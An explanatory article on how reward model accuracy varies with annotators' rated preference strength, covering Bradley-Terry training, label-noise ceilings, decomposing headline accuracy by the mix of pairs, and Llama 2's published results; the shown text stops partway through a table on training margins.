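# Reward model accuracy by rated preference strength

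## Reward models, comparison pairs and ratings of preference strength

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, its score for that response. Developers of chatbots and other language models use it as a stand-in for human judges, so it should give higher scores to responses that people would prefer. To measure its quality, they usually have people compare many pairs of responses and report the model's accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Some developers also ask people to rate how much better the preferred response is. With these ratings, one can compute accuracy separately for pairs that people found easy to tell apart and pairs they found nearly equal, and the two accuracies differ widely.

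### What a reward model is for

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that made ChatGPT possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. Developers need the second step because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Most people can tell a better answer from a worse one, however, and they find this much easier than writing the better answer themselves.

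Once fitted, the reward model can score responses that no person has read. A developer can use the scores in reinforcement learning, or generate several responses to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Meta did both for the chat version of Llama 2, a family of language models (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *LLAMA 2*, 2023).

### How developers collect comparison pairs

For Llama 2, an annotator first wrote a prompt. Two variants of the chat model each produced a response, at varying settings of randomness, and the annotator chose the more helpful one or, in a separate exercise, the safer one. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million such comparisons in weekly batches. It kept collecting them because the chat model kept changing, and a reward model is less accurate on kinds of response that were not in its training data. The team held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch for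 testing.

OpenAI had done similar work three years earlier. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labellers a Reddit post and two summaries of it. The summaries came from several versions of the model and from the people who had written the posts. Before seeing the post, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which revealed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Usually only one labeller judged each comparison.

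Either way, the result is a comparison pair, made up of one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. As Lambert points out, the label records only which response the annotator preferred, so both may be correct or both wrong. How hard the comparisons are depends partly on which models the developer samples from. If every rejected response is obviously bad, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reward model may learn coarse preferences about refusals or formatting and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

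### The Bradley-Terry model and the training loss

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them start from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

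Writing each strength as p = e^r, where r can be any number, gives the form that reward models use:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). Adding the same constant to every reward therefore changes nothing, and a score means little by itself. When the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 raises it to 73%, a difference of 2 to 88% and a difference of 3 to 95%. Under this model, people sometimes choose the worse response, and they do so more often when the two rewards are close.

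The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out one number where it used to predict the next word. Call its score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one the score gap. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^−gap) ).

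The loss on a pair is about 0.05 when the preferred response's reward is 3 higher than the other's, 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, and 3.05 when the preferred response's reward is 3 lower. Training with this loss is logistic regression on differences of rewards.

This loss does not use ratings of preference strength, such as "much better". Lambert reports that the most common practice is to discard the rating and keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Llama 2 was an exception. Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin from the gap between the two scores inside the loss, using a large margin for pairs with a strong rating and a small one for the rest, so that training pushed the scores of clearly different responses further apart. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) illustrate a drawback of the margin in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the paper behind a rated dataset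 from NVIDIA. If the margin is 3 and the reward model scores the right response 1 point higher, the loss is 2.13, a heavy penalty for a correct ordering. They preferred to multiply the ordinary loss by the rating, which gives 0.94 in the same case. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it.

### Pairwise accuracy

Developers test a reward model by using it to score both responses in comparison pairs that were not used in training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, and random guessing would give 50%.

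Accuracy depends only on whether the reward model scores the chosen response higher, not on how much higher, so two models with equal accuracy can have quite different losses. It also treats the annotator's choice as correct. A reward model that prefers the other response counts as wrong, even if a second annotator would have chosen that response.

### Four rating scales

Developers have asked annotators to rate preference strength in several ways. Besides Llama 2, HelpSteer2-Preference and the OpenAI summaries, the best-documented case is MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed it together with HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset.

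| Data | Described by | What the annotator can answer | Tie allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Touvron and colleagues | The chosen response is significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better / unsure | No |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Wang and colleagues | −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 3: much better, better or slightly better, with the sign giving the preferred response; or "neither response is valid" | No |
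| OpenAI summaries | Stiennon and colleagues | Nine points of confidence that one summary is better than the other | Yes |
| MultiPref | Zhang and colleagues | Either response is significantly or slightly better, or the two tie | Yes |

Pairs rated at the strong end of a scale are clear pairs, and those at the weak end are close pairs. The scales do not all measure the same thing. OpenAI asked labellers how confident they were, while NVIDIA asked how large the difference was. A labeller may be certain that a summary with one typing error is worse than the same summary without it, yet think the difference trivial. Llama 2's lowest level combines the two measures, since "negligibly better" describes size and "unsure" describes confidence. People also use the same scale differently. OpenAI's researchers worked out a separate threshold for each labeller, above which that person's choices would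 match the researchers' own 80% of the time.

Wang and colleagues deliberately left out a tie option by using an even number of levels, which has no midpoint. They wanted to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look harder at small differences. Annotators also had to justify each choice in writing, and some wrote that the two responses were equal, which they could not record on the scale.

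*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forced choices distort what a reward model learns about preference strength. If people have to choose between responses they regard as tied, their answers look like any other preference in the data, and a reward model fitted to that data will show score gaps far from the true ones. The argument assumes that human preferences follow a version of the Bradley-Terry model that includes ties. That may not hold exactly, but even without the full model, a reluctant choice and an eager one look the same in the data once the strength rating is removed.

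### What "slightly better" and "much better" mean in practice

Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, annotators choosing a preference level were to weigh instruction following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. They were to choose "slightly better" when the responses were similarly appropriate and the difference was minor or a matter of personal taste, but not when one response was more correct or followed the instructions better. "Much better" was for significant differences, such as when only one response was correct or only one followed all the instructions.

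The example for "slightly better" is a request to describe photosynthesis, the effect of varying light on it, and how plants have adapted. One response gives the stages in a numbered list and the effects of low and high light in bullet points. The other covers much of the same material in three short paragraphs. Both are correct. The annotator preferred the first for its style, formatting and a few additional facts, but a reader who likes plain paragraphs could reasonably have preferred the second.

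In the "much better" example, the prompt asks for a list of four actions that can increase the emission of oxygen, marked with lower-case letters starting from D. One response runs from d to g and proposes planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants. The other uses capital letters and recommends respiration and exercise, both of which consume oxygen. The choice between them hardly depends on taste, since anyone can see the capital letters and check the oxygen claims in a school biology book.

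The middle level is less clearly defined. Its example compares two short paragraphs on the benefits of renewable energy, and the annotator writes only that one "could consider" the first better because it adds something about the transition from fossil fuels. That sounds no stronger than the verdict on photosynthesis. The guidelines assign minor differences in clarity and formatting to "slightly better", and a response that is "clearer and/or better formatted" to "better", so choosing between the two depends a good deal on the annotator's judgment.

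Annotators are told to prefer the shorter of two responses when they find them tied in every respect. Some "slightly better" labels may therefore reflect this rule rather than a real preference.

Still, the preference ratings closely match the same annotators' helpfulness scores. Annotators first scored each response separately on a five-point scale, and the difference between the two scores correlates with the preference rating at 0.90. When they rated one response "much better", the helpfulness scores differed by three or four points in 93% of cases. This mostly shows that annotators were consistent with themselves, since the same people made both judgements during the same task, but it also suggests that they used the levels to mark different strengths of preference.

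### Three things called preference strength

The literature uses "preference strength" for three quantities: the annotator's rating, the share of annotators who agree, and the reward model's own score gap.

A rating of preference strength needs only one annotator, who reports how strongly they prefer one response to the other. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) call such self-reports inherently noisy in *ResponseRank*. Their method trains a reward model to reproduce a ranking of pairs by preference strength, and they tested it on MultiPref with different measures of strength. Ranking by agreement among annotators raised the score on RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Ranking by stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. However, MultiPref has only two levels of stated strength, which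 limited the information the ratings could provide.

Agreement requires several annotators, and can be high where every rating is weak. Four people may all find one response slightly better. They may also split two against two, each side finding its own favourite significantly better, and this is no mere theoretical possibility: Zhang and colleagues found pairs on which some annotators significantly preferred one response and others the opposite one, 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Published ratings can blur the distinction further. The figure in HelpSteer2-Preference is a rounded average of the three most similar ratings for a pair, so one "much better" and two "slightly better" come out as "better", a verdict that nobody gave. (Pairs that average to zero drop out of the dataset.)

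The score gap requires no annotators beyond those who supplied the training data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, define preference strength as this gap. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and averaged the gaps. A pair in which the chosen response refuses to reveal a singer's home address and the rejected one supplies it had an average gap of 9.16. A pair of near-identical questions in reply to someone who wanted a running routine had a gap of 0.0027. A pair about studying for a test had a gap of −5.86, meaning that on average the models scored the rejected response much higher than the chosen one. The measure is useful for finding doubtful labels, but using it to break down a reward model's own accuracy would be circular, because a pair with a negative gap is by definition one that the model gets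 wrong.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores should determine what share of people would choose the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1, for example, corresponds to 73%. Actual reward models do not follow this relationship. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the majority labels of MultiPref. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the model gave the higher-scoring response an average probability of 66% of being preferred, compared with 79% on pairs where the annotators agreed on a winner. Its score gaps on pairs where annotators disagreed were similar to those on pairs where they agreed.

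Of these measures, only the annotator's rating can be collected from a single person and does not depend on the reward model under test. Most published results don't use it. They report one accuracy for the whole test set, combining clear and close pairs. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, for example, scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness test set. That figure alone doesn't show whether the accuracy reflects the reward model or the particular pairs in the test set.

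## Why accuracy should fall on close pairs, and how the mix of pairs sets the average

A perfect reward model would still have low accuracy on a test set full of close pairs, because people choose inconsistently between responses of nearly equal quality. One can use the Bradley-Terry model to calculate the expected accuracy before collecting any data.

### What a perfect reward model would score

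The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden true reward. Suppose a reward model always gives the higher score to the response with the higher true reward, and its developers test it against labels from one annotator per pair. Its expected accuracy is then the share of annotators who choose the better response, which is 55% for a reward difference of 0.2, 73% for 1, and 95% for 3. No reward model could do better on the same pairs unless it could predict which annotator would judge each pair and what that annotator would prefer.

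*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this randomness to differences between people. In this account, each annotator adds a personal bias to the true reward of each response and picks the response with the larger total. The result is the Bradley-Terry model if the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, and the Thurstone model of 1927 if it follows a normal distribution. Under the Thurstone model, annotators choose the better response 58%, 84% and 99.9% of the time for the same three differences. Accuracy should fall on close pairs under any model in which annotators pick the better response more often as the difference grows.

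A test set contains reward differences of many sizes, and the best possible accuracy depends on their spread. Sun and colleagues work out the case of two random responses from one language model, with normally distributed rewards. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, so a perfect reward model would score the same. The figure rises to 78% for a standard deviation of 2 and 84% for 3.2. (The paper reports these percentages for the variance of a single response's reward, but they match the variance of the difference between two.) Pairs that match a strong model against a weak one usually have larger differences than pairs sampled from a single model, so the same reward model will usually score higher on them.

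Inconsistent choices can come from an unclear prompt as well as from similar responses. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) divides the reward difference by a noise scale that varies with the prompt. At a reward difference of 1, raising the scale from 1 to 2, as might suit a vaguely worded request, lowers the share of people who choose the better response from 73% to 62%. Because the choices depend only on the ratio of difference to noise, the labels alone cannot show whether the responses are similar or the prompt is unclear.

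Forcing annotators to choose lowers the figures slightly further. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* assumes that annotators who see a tie but have to pick a winner choose between the two responses at random. If people regard equally good responses as tied a third of the time, its formula gives 71% instead of 73% for a reward difference of 1.

### The label noise ceiling

A similar calculation works without any assumption about rewards. Let p be the probability that a label matches the majority view, meaning the response that most annotators would choose. Let q be the probability that the reward model favours that response, and call q its true accuracy. If the errors of the label and the model are independent, the two can match in two ways. Both agree with the majority, with probability qp, or both go against it, with probability (1 − q)(1 − p). Therefore

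measured accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

A perfect model has q = 1, so its measured accuracy is p. This is the label noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach given how often the labels differ from the majority view.

Label noise also shrinks the differences between models. Measured accuracy equals (1 − p) + q(2p − 1), so each extra point of true accuracy q adds only 2p − 1 points to it. With p at 84%, reward models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% score 70.4% and 77.2%. On close pairs with p at 55%, models with true accuracies of 60% and 90% score 51% and 54%.

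Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, asked how many noisily labelled test items are worth one perfectly labelled item, and found the number surprisingly low for realistic error rates. For a reward model with a true accuracy of 90%, the formula above implies that one perfect label is worth about four noisy ones when p is 84% and about 280 when p is 55%.

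Developers need p to find the ceiling, but they cannot observe it directly. Most preference datasets do not even report what share of raters preferred the chosen response, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. Developers can instead estimate p from how often annotators agree. Two annotators who each match the majority view with probability p, independently of each other, agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree on 73% of pairs, p is about 84%.

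*TripScore* (2025), a paper on scoring AI travel plans, applies the same reasoning to judgements with three possible answers. Its annotators agreed 71.7% of the time, which implies that each matched the truth 83.9% of the time. A model that agreed with annotators 60.3% of the time therefore had an estimated true accuracy of 68.9%. The paper tested its assumptions by using them to predict how often three annotators would all agree, and the prediction was close to the observed 59%. This test could not check the assumptions if there were only two possible answers, because the pairwise agreement rate would then determine the three-way rate. The same test on comparison pairs therefore needs at least four annotators.

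The estimate does not depend heavily on the strong assumption that annotators are independent. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, assume only that one annotator is at least as likely as usual to be right when another is right. For equally accurate annotators, p is then at most the square root of the agreement rate. With 73% agreement, p is at most 85%, only a point above the earlier estimate.

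Developers can raise the ceiling on accuracy by collecting several labels per pair. If 60% of people prefer one response, a majority of five annotators will choose it 68% of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy alongside the error that no model could remove. It estimates that this accounts for at least a third of the error on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts with emotion labels.

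### Where independence fails

The formula for measured accuracy assumes that the model is no more likely to err where the labels are noisy. This is doubtful for preferences, because annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), and a reward model probably errs more on these too. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves a more general formula with a term for the covariance between the noise rate and the model's chance of being right. When the model errs mostly on noisy pairs, this term makes measured accuracy higher than the simple formula predicts.

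Suppose half of a test set consists of clear pairs, on which p and q are both 95%, and the other half of close pairs, on which both are 60%. p and q each average 77.5% over the whole set, and putting these averages into the simple formula gives 65%. The model actually scores 90.5% on the clear pairs and 52% on the close ones, or 71% overall. A developer who worked backwards from 71% using the correct average p would estimate the model's true accuracy at 89%, eleven points too high. The simple formula is exact within each half, which is one reason to analyse clear and close pairs separately.

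Estimating p from agreement has the same problem. Two annotators would also agree on 71% of these pairs, which would imply that p is 83%, but its average is 77.5%. This method overestimates the average whenever p varies between pairs, so the 84% estimated from 73% agreement is more likely to be too high than too low.

Shared habits can also create dependence. Suppose the annotators who labelled the test set also labelled the training data, and favour long answers more than most people do. The reward model will learn this preference and disagree with the majority on the same pairs as they do. Its measured accuracy could then exceed the supposed ceiling.

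Without assumptions about how the model's errors relate to the labeling errors, measured accuracy only loosely constrains the model's true accuracy. If 16% of labels are wrong and a model disagrees with 25% of all labels, the model could be wrong on anywhere from 9% to 41% of pairs. Lam and Stork also derived upper and lower bounds for cases where the errors are not independent.

### Headline accuracy as a weighted average

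When developers report one accuracy for a whole test set, they are reporting an average of the accuracies at each rated strength, weighted by the share of pairs at that strength:

headline accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ,

where w is the share of pairs at a given strength and a is the accuracy there. This is an identity, true of any test set with ratings. In the following invented case, one reward model faces two test sets and has the same accuracy at each strength in both.

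| Rated strength | Accuracy | Share of test set A | Share of test set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Better | 75% | 30% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Negligibly better | 52% | 10% | 40% |
| **Headline accuracy** | | **75.7%** | **62.8%** |

The mix of preference strengths alone produces a 12.9-point difference in accuracy between the two test sets. It can also reverse the ranking of two reward models. A model that is 3 points more accurate at every strength would score 65.8% on test set B, almost ten points below the less accurate model's score on test set A.

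The mix of pairs affects accuracy ceilings in the same way. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which panels of five designers compared AI-generated graphic designs, gives a ceiling of 76.7% for a model that is right whenever the panel clearly favoured one design and guesses when the panel was split. This implies that panels split on about 47% of pairs. The limit is rough, since a good model might beat guessing on some split pairs. A dataset with fewer split pairs would have a higher ceiling, even with the same designers. *TASTE* calls absolute accuracy misleading on its own and asks for a breakdown by level of agreement alongside it.

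### Dividing a difference between two test sets

With accuracies and shares for each strength, one can divide the difference between two headline figures into a part due to the mix and a part due to accuracy within each strength. Demographers do the same when they compare death rates in populations of different ages. For test sets A and B,

headline A − headline B = Σ (w_A − w_B) a_A + Σ w_B (a_A − a_B),

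where Σ means adding up over all the strengths. The first sum is the part due to the mix, and the second is the part due to accuracy.

Suppose one developer reports that a reward model averages 75.7% on test set A, with the accuracies in the table. Another reports 61.3% for a different reward model on test set B, where its accuracies are 84%, 72%, 59% and 52%, from the clearest pairs to the closest. The two averages differ by 14.4 points. If the first model kept the same accuracy at each preference strength but was tested on B's mix of pairs, it would average 62.8%. By this calculation, the mix accounts for 12.9 points of the gap, and the models' different accuracies at each preference strength account for the other 1.5.

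The mix of test set A is an equally legitimate reference. With that mix, the accuracies from B would average 72.2%, so the mix accounts for 10.9 points and accuracy for 3.5. This split differs from the one based on B's mix because the largest gap in accuracy, 6 points, is on the clearest pairs, which make up 40% of A but 10% of B. Some analysts average the two splits, which here gives 11.9 points for the mix and 2.5 for accuracy, but this is a convention and doesn't make either reference mix the right one. If one model were better on clear pairs and the other on close pairs, even the sign of the accuracy part could depend on the mix.

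An alternative is to reweight both sets of results to a common mix before comparing them. For example, *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) checked an automatic judge of images against four human annotators, using a sample with seven images for each combination of experimental condition and judge's score, which gave rare scores as much weight as common ones. Without reweighting, the estimate of the judge's bias in one condition was off by more than 0.38, on a scale where the annotators' average labels ranged from 0.82 to 1.26.

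Some of the difference that remains after reweighting may come from the labels rather than the reward models. Annotators on one project may say "slightly better" where those on another would say "better", and one set of labels may be noisier. Reweighting is most informative when both test sets use the same scale and guidelines.

### Strength ratings are not an independent measure of difficulty

When the same annotator gives both the choice and the rating, a single misreading can affect both, and this alone can make accuracy lower on pairs with weaker ratings. Khorasani and colleagues describe a model in which the annotator forms an impression equal to the true difference plus random noise, and the impression's position on a scale determines both the choice and the rating. Suppose that every pair in a test set has a true difference of 1 and that the noise is logistic. Annotators say "slightly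 better" when the size of the impression, in either direction, is below 1, "better" when it is between 1 and 3, and "much better" when it is above 3. A perfect reward model would then score 61% on the "slightly better" pairs, 79% on the "better" pairs and 87% on the "much better" pairs, because weaker ratings contain a larger share of wrong choices, even though all the pairs are equally hard.

Careless ratings have the opposite effect. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) points out that a strength rating can be wrong by varying degrees, while the only possible error in a plain choice is picking the wrong response. If annotators sometimes rate a clear pair "slightly better" and a close pair "much better", the accuracies at those two levels move closer together.

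A better test takes the rating from some annotators and the choice from another. Khorasani and colleagues did this with HelpSteer3, a later NVIDIA dataset, and found somewhat less agreement with weakly rated choices. When they reused the annotations that had produced the label, agreement was 100% at every strength, but they disregarded this result because the check was not independent.

### Sampling error in small groups of pairs

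Splitting a test set also leaves fewer pairs at each strength. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n pairs is √(a(1 − a)/n). For 100 pairs and an accuracy near 50%, it is 5 points, so a measured 55% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 45% to 65%. Meta held back 1,000 pairs from each batch for Llama 2, and a strength level that makes up a tenth of a test set that size has only 100 pairs.

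An accuracy of 55% is two standard errors above guessing when measured on about 400 pairs. Distinguishing the mediocre model's 51% on close pairs from the excellent model's 54% by the same standard takes about 2,200 pairs per model if the two models are tested on different pairs. Testing both on the same pairs usually takes fewer, because the two scores then share much of the random variation in the labels.

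The formula is unreliable near 100%, since a model with no errors in 20 pairs would have a standard error of zero. Khorasani and colleagues avoid this problem by using Wilson intervals. For a group in which all 1,864 votes agreed, their interval runs from 99.79% to 100%. The formula also treats every pair as independent, but pairs from the same prompt tend to be easy or hard together. For their main comparison, the researchers therefore estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts instead of single votes.

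## Llama 2's published accuracy for each preference rating

The best-known breakdown of reward model accuracy by preference strength is in Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2. Its reward models are old, but the paper gives the accuracy of two models on two test sets at each of four preference ratings. These figures are enough to estimate how much the mix of clear and close pairs affected each model's average accuracy.

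### Two reward models and two test sets

For the safety comparisons, annotators wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Safety and helpfulness can conflict (clear instructions for making a bomb are helpful but unsafe), so Touvron and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each.

The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus samples of its safety comparisons and of public datasets. The safety model was trained mostly on Meta's safety comparisons and a public set of harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic, with helpfulness data making up only a tenth of the total.

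The test pairs came from 14 weekly batches, 1,000 from each, so neither test set can contain more than 14,000 pairs. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, so the early ones make up a much larger share of the test pairs than of the data as a whole. The first seven contain 20% of the comparisons but supplied half of the test pairs.

### Accuracy at each rating

| Test set | Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
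|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Meta Safety | Helpfulness | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta Helpfulness | Safety | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |

In every row, accuracy falls with each step down the scale. Touvron and colleagues expected this, since the choice between two similar responses depends on fine details and on the annotator's taste.

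On pairs rated "slightly better", the safety model scored 65.7% on its own test set, and the helpfulness model scored 60.9% on its own. On pairs rated "negligibly better / unsure", both scored about 55%, which is near chance. Annotators had no tie option, so they also had to use this rating when they saw no difference. These results are commonly summarized as showing that reward models do little better than chance on "slightly better" pairs, but that is true only of the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs.

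The 55% does not show how good the models were on those pairs, because nobody knows how reliable the labels were. Suppose the helpfulness model's errors were independent of the labelling errors. If 55% of the labels matched the view of most annotators, the model's score of 54.7% would be close to the best possible. If 65% of the labels did, the same score would imply that the model matched the majority view on about 66% of pairs, and if 75% did, about 59%.

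### Why the two averages are so close

At every rating, the safety model was more accurate on the safety test set than the helpfulness model was on the helpfulness test set. The gap was 13.6 points for the clearest pairs, then 8.8, 4.8 and 0.6 points as the pairs got closer. Yet the overall averages, 64.5% and 63.2%, differ by only 1.3 points. Weighting the four ratings equally would give averages of 72.9% and 66.0%.

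The likely explanation is that the safety test set contained more close pairs. The paper does not list the share of pairs at each rating, but the averages imply that the two test sets had different mixes of ratings, provided that every pair counted equally. Any mix that gives the helpfulness model its 63.2% average would give the safety model between 68% and 69.4% on its own test set if both sets shared that mix, but the safety model scored 64.5%.

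A similar calculation limits the share of the clearest pairs. If w is the share of "significantly better" pairs in the safety test set, the average is lowest when all the other pairs have the weakest rating. The safety model scored 39.0 points higher on the clearest pairs than on the closest, so

55.3 + 39.0w ≤ 64.5,

and w is at most about 24%. For the helpfulness test set, the same calculation gives about 33%. At least 56% of the safety pairs must have had one of the two weakest ratings, compared with at least 34% of the helpfulness pairs. These are only limits, and the actual shares may have been well inside them.

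The 1.3-point difference also splits into a part due to accuracy and a part due to the mix, as in the comparison of two invented test sets above. If both test sets had the helpfulness set's mix, the safety model's average would be 4.9 to 6.2 points higher than the helpfulness model's. If both had the safety set's mix, it would be 3.7 to 4.3 points higher. Either way, the difference in mix offset most of the safety model's advantage in accuracy.

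### The same reward model on both test sets

Comparing each model on its own test set changes both the model and the pairs. The helpfulness model was tested on both sets, so its results show the effect of changing only the pairs. It was more accurate on the safety set than on the helpfulness set by 9.2 percentage points for "significantly better" pairs, 5.7 points for "better" pairs and 2.9 points for "slightly better" pairs, but it was 0.2 points less accurate on the closest pairs. Its average accuracy was still slightly lower on the safety set, at 62.8% compared with 63.2%.

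Since the model was the same, the lower average must come from the safety set's larger share of close pairs, again provided that each pair counted equally. The model was better at judging safety wherever annotators had seen more than a negligible difference, but a developer who saw only the averages would conclude that it handled the two kinds of comparison about equally well.

These results also show that pairs with the same rating can differ in difficulty. On pairs rated "significantly better", the safety model's accuracy on its own test set is 13.6 points higher than the helpfulness model's on its own. Testing the helpfulness model on the safety pairs instead of the helpfulness pairs accounts for 9.2 of those points, and replacing it with the safety model adds the other 4.4. Annotators used the same labels for both kinds of comparison, but a "significantly better" response was easier for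 a reward model to identify on safety. Reweighting two test sets to the same mix of ratings therefore would not make them equally hard.

### Two reward models on the same test set

On Llama 2's helpfulness test set, the safety reward model averaged 56.2% accuracy and the helpfulness reward model 63.2%. Both models were tested on the same pairs, so the 7.0-point difference must come from the models, not from the mix of preference ratings. The difference is unsurprising because little of the safety model's training data concerned helpfulness.

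The mix of ratings in the test set still affects how large the difference looks. The helpfulness model was ahead by 16.1 points on "significantly better" pairs, 10.0 on "better" pairs, 7.1 on "slightly better" pairs and 2.5 on the closest pairs. A test set of only the closest pairs would have made the specialist and non-specialist models look almost equal. Label noise is one likely reason for the smaller gap on close pairs, although the models' true accuracies may also have been more similar there.

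Meta also tested other developers' models on the same pairs as its own models. GPT-4, which was shown both responses and asked to choose the better one, scored 58.6% on helpfulness and 58.1% on safety. Open Assistant's public reward model scored 53.8% and 53.4%, and SteamSHP-XL scored 52.8% and 43.8%. Since the pairs were the same, their mix does not explain why Meta's models scored higher. But Meta's models may have had an advantage, because their training and test pairs came from the same collection effort and the same series of chat models.

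Average accuracy varied even more between test sets. The helpfulness model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, 71.0% on its harmlessness comparisons, 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries, and 80.0% on Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset from an online forum. Its scores across all test sets ranged from 62.8% to 80.0%, a spread of 17.2 points. On Meta's own helpfulness pairs, it beat SteamSHP-XL, the weakest model tested, by only 10.4 points. Touvron and colleagues did not break down the public dataset results by preference strength, so it is unknown how much the mix of strong and weak preferences contributed to the higher scores on those datasets.

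### Pairs with one unsafe response

For the safety comparisons, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. Touvron and colleagues used these labels to break down the safety model's accuracy a second way. They also compared versions of the model trained with and without an extra loss term that taught it to separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

| | Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Average | Unsafe responses detected |
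|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the safety data | 18% | 47% | 35% | | |
| Accuracy without the additional term | 93.0% | 56.0% | 59.5% | 63.7% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy with the additional term | 94.3% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 64.5% | 90.4% |

The final model, which included the term, was very good at preferring a safe response to an unsafe one, but its accuracy averaged only about 58% on the other 82% of pairs. Its overall average of 64.5% is therefore a poor estimate of its accuracy on either kind of pair.

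The clearest safety pairs may have been so easy because often only the rejected response was unsafe. The reward model scored 94.3% both on pairs where only the rejected response was unsafe and on pairs rated "significantly better". The match could be a coincidence, but annotators had good reason to give their strongest rating when one response was dangerous and the other was not. A reward model can often recognise such a pair by reading just one of the responses, for example when one explains how to carry out a crime and the other refuses.

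Meta's selection of pairs also helped the safety model. The team left out every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would also find safer responses better. If those pairs had stayed in the test set, a model that favoured the safe response would have been marked wrong on them. Touvron and colleagues describe no similar filter for the helpfulness data, so part of the safety model's advantage on clear pairs may come from cleaner labels.

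The additional loss term raised average accuracy by only 0.8 points, but the share of unsafe responses that the model detected, by scoring them below a fixed threshold, rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Average accuracy can miss this improvement because it measures only how the model ranks the two responses in a pair. A model may rank an unsafe response below a safe one and still score both above the threshold.

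Meta seems to have weighted every pair about equally in its averages, at least for safety. Weighting the final model's three accuracies by the shares in the table gives 64.7%, close to the published 64.5%, whereas weighting the three groups equally would give 70.4%.

The helpfulness figures fit this assumption less well. Even allowing for rounding, the helpfulness test set could produce both models' averages only if at least 54% of its pairs had the weakest rating, at least 20% had the strongest, and no more than 15% were rated "slightly better". That mix would be odd, because "slightly better" is the next rating up from the weakest. The published averages may not be exact averages over pairs, so these limits are best treated as approximate. The reversal in the helpfulness model's own results does not depend on the exact limits, but it does depend on the two averages being calculated in the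 same way.

### Training with larger margins for clear pairs

Meta also used the ratings in training, through the margin that it subtracted from the score gap inside the loss. The margin changes how strongly each pair affects the model. When training adjusts the score gap of a pair, the strength of the push is

1 / (1 + e^(gap − margin)).

If the chosen response already scores 1 point higher, the gradient pushing the two scores apart is 0.27 without a margin and 0.88 with a margin of 3. Training with the margin therefore keeps widening the gap for a pair with a clear preference, even when the model already ranks it correctly. The pairs rated closest had a margin of zero, so their loss was unchanged.

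Touvron and colleagues trained the helpfulness model with two different sets of margins and compared the results with training without a margin. The table lists the margins in order, from pairs with the clearest preference to pairs with the closest.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
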